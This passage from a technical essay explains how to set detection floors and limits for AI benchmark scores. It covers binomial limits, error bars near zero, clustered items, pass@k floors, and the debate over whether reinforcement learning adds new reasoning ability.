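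Other researchers have reported abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps persist under continuous measures in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

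A measure that improves smoothly may track something that merely comes before the ability, such as familiarity with the subject, so finding one doesn't show that the ability itself grows gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if it survives changes of measure, items and prompt, and an examination of the mechanism inside the model. If the ability does grow gradually, a finer measure can give a tester early warning while the benchmark score is still zero. A flat result on the finer measure is much less reassuring when the ability can appear abruptly.

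### A new test with its own blank

A laboratory treats a finer measure as a new test. Third-generation TSH tests could measure much smaller amounts than second-generation ones, but laboratories could not reuse the old limits for them. A benchmark tester who changes the measure likewise has to run blanks again.

Partial credit raises the floor, the score expected from guessing. If an answer has five digits and each digit is a token, a system that picks digits at random matches the whole answer once in 100,000 attempts on average, but it averages 0.5 correct digits per answer. An average score of 0.5 digits out of five is therefore not evidence that a system can do arithmetic.

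Rare false passes matter more when a model is sampled until it succeeds. On the film task, the grader accepted any output that contained the title, and some titles were common words such as "it". Small and large models passed these items about equally often, so Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50. A false-pass rate of one in 10,000 would hardly matter in an ordinary test of 100 items, but it is ten times the lowest pass rate that PassUntil can register. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can pass them too often by guessing.

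To get a blank for answer probabilities, one could shuffle the questions, much as Mukherjee and colleagues shuffled traces between tasks, and measure the probability the same model gives each correct answer after the wrong question. Words such as "yes" and "Paris" are fairly likely after many questions. If the average probability is 0.30 after the wrong questions and 0.31 after the right ones, most of the 0.31 is unrelated to answering the questions. Repeating the shuffle many times would give an LoB for that blank.

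The LoD is harder to establish because it requires systems known to have a little of the ability. Early versions of a model that later learned the task are obvious candidates, but whether they already had a little of the ability is the question in dispute. A result above the new LoB would show that the model favours correct answers more than the blank does, but the tester would still need the model to produce some correct answers before concluding that it can do so.

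## How many items it takes to detect a small ability

Once a tester knows a benchmark's floor, the number of items determines how far above it the LoB and LoD lie. If the grader marks every item right or wrong, the tester can calculate both limits before running the system under test.

### Calculating the limits

Suppose a system has the same probability p of getting each item right, and its result on one item reveals nothing about its result on another. The number of right answers out of n items then follows the binomial distribution:

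P(exactly k right) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

With p set to the floor, the LoB is the smallest count of right answers that a blank exceeds in no more than 5% of tests. On 30 four-option items, a random guesser averages 7.5 right answers. It gets more than 11 right in 5.07% of tests, which is slightly too often, and more than 12 right in 2.2%, so the LoB is 12 right answers, or 40%.

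The LoD is the true rate p at which only 5% of tests fail to exceed that count. With 30 items, it is 56.6%. A system that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest has a true rate of 50%, and the test would miss it 18% of the time. The system would have to know 42% of the answers to reach the LoD.

With 198 four-option items, the size of GPQA Diamond, the LoB is 60 right answers, or 30.3%, and the LoD is 36.1%. A system needs to know about 15% of the answers to reach that LoD.

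The table gives exact limits for three floors. A floor of 10% corresponds to guessing among ten options.

| Items | Floor 0%: LoB, LoD | Floor 10%: LoB, LoD | Floor 25%: LoB, LoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0%, 9.5% | 20%, 36% | 40%, 57% |
| 120 | 0%, 2.5% | 15%, 21% | 32%, 39% |
| 198 | 0%, 1.5% | 14%, 18% | 30%, 36% |
| 500 | 0%, 0.6% | 12%, 15% | 28%, 32% |
| 2,500 | 0%, 0.12% | 11%, 12% | 26%, 28% |

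The limits move in small jumps because the number of right answers is always a whole number. With 29 four-option items, the LoB is 11 right answers and the LoD is 55%. Adding a thirtieth item raises the LoB to 12, which makes the test slightly worse at detecting ability.

The floor matters more than the number of items. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the distance between the floor and the LoD if the floor is 25%, but cuts it to a quarter if the floor is zero. To detect a true rate 5 percentage points above the floor, a tester needs 59 items if the floor is zero and about 860 if it is 25%. To detect a rate one point above the floor, the tester needs 299 items and more than 20,000, respectively.

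### The rule of three for a floor of zero

If a blank never passes an item, the LoB is zero and any success is a detection. The test misses a system only when the system fails all n items, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

LoD = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. A tester can use the same formula to work out which success rates a score of zero rules out. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a test of cyberattack skills, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 9.5%. If it fails all 120 tasks in a longer test, the tester can rule out rates above 2.5%, with the usual 5% risk of being wrong.

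Currie's detector with no background follows the same rule, since a source must average 3 counts for an analyst to detect it reliably. For a well-known background of B counts, Currie's formula puts the detection limit at 2.71 + 3.29√B counts above the background. In a benchmark, B is the number of items that a blank passes on average. The formula gives these LoDs:

| Items and floor | B | LoD from Currie's formula | Exact LoD |
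|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items, 0% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 120 items, 1.6% | 1.9 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 198 items, 25% | 49.5 | 38% | 36% |
| 30 items, 25% | 7.5 | 64% | 57% |

Currie's formula works well for low floors but puts the limit of detection (LoD) too high for high ones. It was designed for radiation counts, which have no maximum and vary more than the number of right answers, which can't exceed the number of items, n.

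The 3/n rule holds only if the floor is zero, and even very rare false passes can invalidate it. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in a thousand, a blank averages 2.5 passes on 2,500 items. The LoB then rises from zero to five passes, and the LoD from 0.12% to 0.42%. A tester who wants to detect very small abilities therefore has to check the grader as well as write more items.

### Testing the 5% threshold

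The advice to ignore ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% came from experience, but we can check it with the binomial distribution. If we take the brute-force program Icecuber as the blank, the floor on the 120 puzzles is 1.6%. A system with that true rate would solve more than three puzzles in 12.7% of tests and more than four in 4.4%. The limit of blank is therefore four puzzles, or 3.3%, and the limit of detection is 7.5%.

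The best score that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 was 3.0%, so none exceeds this LoB. Their 5% threshold was slightly stricter than necessary, because it requires six solved puzzles and five would already exceed the LoB. CompressARC, a tiny network, scored 4%, which is above the LoB but below their threshold.

A blank with a true rate of 1.6% would solve six or more puzzles in only 1.3% of tests. But a system with some real ability can miss the threshold. One with a true rate of exactly 5% would score below 5% in 44% of tests, and a system needs a true rate of 8.6% to reach the threshold 95% of the time.

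The floor is the weakest part of this calculation, since Icecuber's 1.6% represents only about two puzzles out of 120. That result is compatible with any true rate from 0.2% to 5.9%, so the LoB could be anywhere from 0.8% to 10%.

Icecuber may also be too weak a blank. Chollet and colleagues removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest, including Icecuber, had solved. That filter might have removed fewer of the puzzles that a different search program can solve. Running several such programs on all three evaluation sets (360 puzzles in total) would give a much more reliable floor.

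### Error bars at and near zero

Many testers calculate error bars instead of an LoB and LoD. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For a score s on n right-or-wrong items, the 95% interval is:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the score is zero, the expression under the root is also zero, so the error bar has no width, as though the tester were certain the system could never succeed. If the score is a little above zero, part of the bar lies below zero. For o3's 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the bar runs from −0.1% to 6.1%.

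Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in results from real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions. These are the intervals that different methods give for a system that fails all of 20 questions:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap (resampling the observed results) | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson interval | 0% to 16.1% |
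| Bayesian interval, all true rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) interval | 0% to 16.8% |

The bootstrap fails because every resample of 20 failures is also 20 failures. The Wilson interval uses the scatter expected at each possible true rate instead of the scatter implied by the observed score. The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from the same equation as the LoD. Its upper end is higher than the 13.9% that the rule of three gives for 20 items, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk at each end.

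To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% bell-curve intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every test size. The Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and both take a line or two of code.

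Their simulated systems had true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were near the floor, where the bell-curve interval is least reliable. A system with a true accuracy of 2% scores zero on 13% of 100-item tests, and the interval then misses the true accuracy. Across all tests of this system, the interval contains the true accuracy only about 87% of the time.

The lower end of the Bayesian interval is always above zero, even after a run of failures, so the interval can't show whether a system has any ability at all. A tester still needs an LoB for that.

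### Items that share a source

The binomial calculation assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A system that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to calculate clustered standard errors. These add a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which increases the standard error if such questions tend to go right or wrong together. Miller compared them with ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision:

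| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a score much less precisely.

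*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

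Survey statisticians estimate this loss of precision with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 7.7, and the standard deviation is multiplied by its square root, 2.8.

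If 100 four-option items come from ten templates with the same correlation, the LoB remains 32%, because a random guesser's luck on one variant is independent of its luck on the next. But the scores of a system with some ability scatter 2.8 times as widely, so the LoD rises from about 41% to about 55%. The LoD can rise even more when the floor is zero. If a system always solves either all the variants of a template or none, 100 items from ten templates work like a test of ten items, and the LoD is 26% instead of 3%.

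The LoB also rises if the blank's successes come in groups. For example, a shortcut may work on every variant of one template, and the LoB then depends on how many such templates happen to be in the test.

This is hard to correct for afterwards if a test has few sources. Qiu resampled whole templates instead of single problems, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects. It failed every time when all 40 tasks came from one project, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

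Results from other systems can fill this gap. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the scatter would grow for a typical later submission. The predictions were within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Although the correlation within projects was only about 0.04, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu kept only submissions that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so the correlation may be different for a system that scores near zero.

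### Repeated answers to the same items

Repeating questions is easier than writing new ones. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from randomness in the answers to each question. If a system answers each question K times, only the second part shrinks, to 1/K of its size. In Miller's example, the success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

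Repeating answers can still be worthwhile. In another of Miller's examples, two models take a test of 198 questions, and the smallest difference between them that the test detects 80% of the time is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points.

Miller warns against pooling repeated answers, such as treating ten answers to each of 100 items as 1,000 independent results. Near a floor of zero, this can make the LoD look ten times lower than it is. Suppose a system's true rate is 1%. If it has a 1% chance on every item, ten answers to each of 100 items are as good as 1,000 items, and the LoD is 0.3%. If it instead always solves one kind of item, which makes up 1% of all possible items, and never solves the rest, the nine extra answers per item add nothing and the LoD is still 3%. A tester can get some idea of which case is closer to the truth by checking whether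 the successes fall on the same few items.

Miller advises against making repeated runs agree by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 55% of the time, it will always get it right at temperature zero, and if it does so 45% of the time, it will always get it wrong. The runs then agree, but the score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test, and repeating the same questions can't reduce that dependence.

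### These items, or items like them

If a system always solves one item in a hundred, a tester can easily detect that ability, but only with a set that contains such an item. So the tester has to decide whether to measure how well the system does on this fixed set or how well it would do across the wider population of similar items. In 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* called the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

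The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from the choice of items. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even though their generalized accuracy may be the same.

The LoB changes in the same way:

| Blank | LoB on the same items | LoB on new items of the same kind |
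|---|---|---|
| Random guesser, 30 four-option items | 40% | 40% |
| Icecuber, 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Agent that outputs all the data, 115 τ-bench retail tasks | 9.6% | About 14% |

A random guesser guesses independently on every run, so its LoB is the same for both purposes. The other two blanks solve nearly the same items each time.

o3's score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 is above the floor for the 120 puzzles in the test, but not for similar puzzles in general. o3 solved more of the test puzzles than Icecuber did, and running Icecuber again would hardly change that. But a program as good as Icecuber could easily solve four puzzles in a new set of 120.

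Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that testers want to know the average over all possible questions. This is usually true when a benchmark stands for a general skill. But if testers care about the items themselves, such as the 50 computer systems a company depends on, then benchmark accuracy is the right quantity, and one reliable break-in is enough to show the ability.

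Generalized accuracy also depends on new items being similar to those in the test. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Icecuber scored 39% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on the semi-private ones. With 400 puzzles in one set and 100 in the other, this gap of 22 percentage points is much larger than the 4 or 5 that luck in the choice of puzzles would typically produce. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty was inconsistent across the sets of ARC-AGI-1. They matched the sets of ARC-AGI-2 by human accuracy, but puzzles equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a search program.

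Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only items from the same source. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that adding items reduces the error on the benchmark's own kind of question but doesn't show how well a model handles other wordings or formats.

### More variation than the binomial predicts

Repeated runs often differ by more than the binomial distribution predicts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found this on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They replaced the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of success itself varies around an average and a number called κ (kappa) sets how close to that average it stays. This model fitted the results much better. The ranking of the systems barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

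*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities. The beta-binomial again fitted the results much better than the binomial, because repeated attempts at the same vulnerability had more similar outcomes than independent attempts would. Ten such attempts therefore provide less information than ten independent ones.

Even a modest amount of extra variation can raise the limits considerably. Take the ARC-AGI-2 example again, and suppose that κ is 99. A blank with an average rate of 1.6% then has a slightly different rate on each run, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Perhaps the time limit is tighter on some days, or the software that connects the system to the test has changed. The limits become:

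| Items and floor | Binomial: LoB, LoD | Beta-binomial with κ = 99: LoB, LoD |
|---|---|---|
| 120 items, 1.6% | 3.3%, 7.5% | 5.0%, 12% |
| 120 items, 0% | 0%, 2.5% | 0%, 3.7% |
| 2,500 items, 0% | 0%, 0.12% | 0%, 0.9% |

The last row changes most, because extra items average out chance variation on single items but not a difference that affects the whole run. A tester who wants the lower figure needs to repeat the run on different days and under slightly different conditions, as laboratories do.

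Ordinary error bars may be far too narrow. *Messing*, a 2026 study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is 50% too small, the true one is twice as large. For 198 four-option items, that doubling would raise the LoB from 30% to about 35% and the LoD from 36% to about 47%.

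For agents, scores also vary with the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how well their rankings would hold up under other conditions. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that score differences reflect only real differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of a model and a harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, because some models do better with one harness and some with another.

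Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had used so few harnesses. Adding items also has a limited effect on the LoD. If a model's score varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the LoD for the model itself stays about 5 points above the LoB (1.645 × 3), however many items the test has. To lower it, the tester has to run the model with more harnesses and average the results.

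## What taking the best of many attempts does to the floor

Averaging several runs makes a score more precise, but many testers keep the best result instead. Some run a whole test repeatedly, perhaps with a different prompt each time, and report the highest score. Others give a system k attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@k). Both practices raise the score of a blank as well as that of an able system, so both raise the floor. Adding items to the test shrinks the effect of choosing the best run but does not change the floor of pass@k.

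### The best of several whole runs

A language model's score can depend heavily on small details of the prompt, such as which worked examples it includes. Researchers therefore try many prompts, often report only the best score, and compare it with the chance rate, which is the average score of a single random guesser. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) proposed instead comparing the best score from t prompts with the best score from t random guessers.

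Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets x or fewer of the n items right, which follows from the binomial distribution. The best of t independent guessers gets x or fewer right only if all of them do, and the probability of that is F(x)^t. Subtracting F(x − 1)^t leaves the probability that the best guesser gets exactly x right. The average of the best score is then:

maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ x × [F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t]

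The sum runs over every x from 0 to n. The result is the ordinary chance rate for one guesser and about 57.5% for ten guessers on 100 two-option items.

This baseline is an average, so the best of t guessers beats it about half the time. To get an LoB, a tester needs the smallest x for which F(x)^t is at least 95%. For 100 two-option items, the figures are:

| Guessers | Average of the best score | LoB for the best score |
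|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 10 | 58% | 63% |
| 200 | 64% | 67% |

A score of 60% is above the LoB for a single run. As the best of ten runs, it is only weak evidence that the model is doing better than guessing, because at least one of ten guessers scores 60% or more a quarter of the time. Using more items greatly reduces this problem. With 1,000 items, the best of ten guessers averages only 52.4%.

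Yauney and Mimno tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with at most 200 items per task. They compressed the models to make the tasks harder. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 prompts for each number of worked examples (one, two or four) and kept the best score for each number. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the chance rate, but 56 of those (22%) were not above the maximum random baseline. Four tasks accounted for 44 of these 56 scores, and eight tasks had none.

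They also tested the winning prompts on held-out items. Beating the chance rate on the first items correctly predicted whether a prompt would beat chance on the new ones 82% of the time, and beating the stronger baseline did so 79% of the time. The chance rate did well mainly because most winning prompts held up, which favors a rule that nearly always predicts success. With equal weight on prompts that held up and prompts that failed, accuracy was 67% for the chance rate and 80% for the stronger baseline.

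The baseline assumes that the t guessers are independent, but a model without the ability may give similar answers whatever the prompt. Its best score over 200 prompts would then tend to be lower than the best score of 200 independent guessers, which makes the baseline too strict. Testing the winning prompt once on new items avoids the problem, because the LoB for a single run applies again.

Readers can't make any of these corrections without knowing how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers from 2023 that tested models with worked examples in the prompt. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of the three gave the number.

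### Crediting an item if any attempt solves it

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 problems with automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy result, because each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of attempts, N, and counted the successes, r. For each problem they calculated:

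pass@k = 1 − C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds on two of ten attempts and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 20% directly and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method gives results that are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

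The floor of pass@k comes from the same formula as a random player's chance of winning at least one level of ARC-AGI-3. If each of a blank's attempts at an item passes with probability c, independently of the others, the floor is:

1 − (1 − c)^k

| Chance of passing on one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
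| 1% (for example, a grader's false passes) | 10% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% (a whole number from 0 to 999) | 1.0% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Pass@10 is clearly useless on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A guessing rate that looks negligible in a single attempt is a less obvious danger. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for rating how easily an agent could guess a benchmark's answers, and it treats expected pass rates below 10% as a minimal problem. A 1% rate is minor if each item gets one attempt, but 100 attempts raise the floor to 63%.

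Taking the best of many attempts also raises the LoB. The AIME mathematics contest has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. With one attempt per problem, a uniform random guesser gets all 30 wrong in 97% of tests, so the LoB is zero. With 256 attempts per problem, the guesser gets at least one attempt right on 6.8 problems on average, and the LoB is 11 problems, or 37%.

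### Guesses that are uneven and repetitive

The formula is exact for a guesser that picks uniformly at random and independently on each attempt, but real models pick some answers more often than others, and this bias stays the same across attempts. A model that always picks option B scores about 25% on four-option items whether k is 1 or 1,000.

Suppose a model without mathematical ability always guesses at random from the same 50 numbers, and the right answer is among them on 30% of problems. It passes 0.6% of single attempts, six times the rate of a uniform guesser. With 256 attempts it solves nearly 30% of the problems, and more attempts cannot take it past 30%. The formula gives 79% for a single-attempt rate of 0.6%, which is the highest floor that rate can produce. The floor is lower when some problems are easier to guess than others. But a tester who assumes uniform guessing may still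 set the floor too low, in this case at 23%.

The floor depends on how a random guesser chooses its answers. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) includes malware questions with nine options, any number of which may be right, and gives credit only for the exact set. A guesser that first picks at random how many options to choose scores 0.63%, while one that always chooses a single option scores 4.3%. With ten attempts per question, these floors rise to about 6% and 27%.

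Reasoning doesn't necessarily make wrong answers more varied. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On questions unlike the training data, a right answer from an 8-billion-parameter model had more agreement than a wrong one in 87% of comparisons with reasoning off and 81% with reasoning on. The lower figure is consistent with the model repeating the same mistake across attempts.

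False passes can also recur on the same tasks. The idle agent on τ-bench passes the same 6% of retail tasks every time, so the floor stays at 6% for any k. If a language model grader instead accepts one wrong answer in a hundred at random, the floor rises to 63% in 100 attempts. A single-attempt false-pass rate is therefore not enough to predict the floor at a larger k.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

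A prominent dispute in AI research depends on how to interpret pass@k. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The model before this training is called the *base model*. The trained model usually scores much higher on a single attempt. It may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not solve, or it may just be more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve sometimes.

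*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as attempts grew to the tens or hundreds. On one set of competition problems, training raised the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

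Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing successes more frequent and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions scored higher than its base model at every k.

The AIME counts alone can't support this conclusion. A uniform guesser with 1,024 attempts per problem would average 19 of 30, and its LoB would be 23. Yue and colleagues looked for lucky answers in several ways. They repeated the comparison on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a whole set of checks, and found the same pattern. They also read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems, those that a model solved on less than 5% of attempts. In one set of school mathematics, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one properly reasoned solution.

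For AIME, the researchers ran something close to a blank by asking the base model many times to answer each problem directly, without reasoning. If it was right occasionally, on less than about 5% of attempts, they treated the problem as guessable and removed it. On the 18 of 30 problems that remained, the base model still caught up with the trained one. The researchers also read the solutions to the hardest of these. Of six problems that the base model had solved and they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution.

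This is good evidence that the base model's successes were not all luck. It is weaker evidence about how many were luck, because the readers checked only whether each problem had at least one valid solution, and they had very few AIME problems to check.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits base models for flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. A smaller language model judged each solution's reasoning several times, and the researchers compared the results of requiring one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable.

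With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks. On another, which includes many physics problems, the trained model didn't improve.

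An automatic judge makes mistakes, and more attempts give it more chances to make one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck on 1% of attempts, and the judge accepts 5% of the flawed solutions behind those answers. If these errors are random, the model will get credit for about 40% of such problems in 1,024 attempts. Accepting a solution only when every verdict on it is favourable reduces this risk but can also reject valid solutions. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand and acknowledge that the judge can be wrong.

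*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) demonstrated the problem of lucky answers with a set of probability questions that had only 30 distinct answers. The base model solved every question when given 8,192 attempts at each. Someone guessing uniformly among the 30 answers would solve 97% of the questions with 100 attempts at each, so the base model's perfect score is no evidence that it can reason about probability.

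### Problems that become solvable

A more direct test is to find problems that the base model never solves and check whether the trained model solves them. But "never" only means "not in the attempts we drew". With the usual 5% risk of error, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures, or 31% after eight.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 976 problems at each stage of training, with 256 attempts per problem. The base model had failed on 265 of them. Early in training, the new model solved 70 of those 265, which looks like a large gain.

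But if a model's success rate stays the same and only one of its 512 attempts across two rounds succeeds, that success is equally likely to fall in either round. Going from no successes to one is therefore very weak evidence of improvement. The probability that all the successes fall in the later round is 25% for two successes and 3% for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 27 had at least two successes and only three had at least five. With hundreds of problems, a few results that strong could occur by chance.

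By the end of training, the model failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, and solved 38 that the base model had not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. If a model already succeeds on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%, so more practice can't raise it. That practice can, however, make the model's attempts less varied, so that it loses rare successes on other problems. When the researchers used a method that concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The changes on two larger benchmarks were close to zero.

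The case for new abilities is somewhat stronger for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) let a model search a small collection of texts for up to five rounds and gave it 64 attempts per question. They trained it on two kinds of question and tested it on 100 of each. One kind required two independent searches. In the other, the second search depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality.

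On each of the two kinds, the trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least ten of the 12 changes would be gains about 2% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the model was not trained on, it gained three and lost three.

The clearest result comes from mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes an image-interpreting model that never solved the harder mazes, even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. Luck in sampling can't easily explain an increase from less than 1% to 10%.

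Results from the autumn of 2026 mostly favour the view that reinforcement learning makes existing successes more frequent:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were right, far too many for luck. The study also found that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.
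- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a standard training method lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't.
- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes that training mainly helps models finish within their length limit and answer reliably, and rarely extends what they can solve. It counts a problem as new if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, which is a lenient standard.
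- *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, as those percentages suggest, the fall was a single problem.

Training helps explain the pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce. Longer training may overcome this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in base models, tasks and length of training.

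Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A model that samples its words at random has some tiny chance of writing almost any solution, so with unlimited attempts nearly every problem would count as solvable. Whether a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two is a new ability or an old one made reliable depends on the success rate we require. Pass@256 puts that threshold at very roughly 1%, and people who choose a different threshold can reach a different verdict from the same data.

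### What a persistent user could obtain

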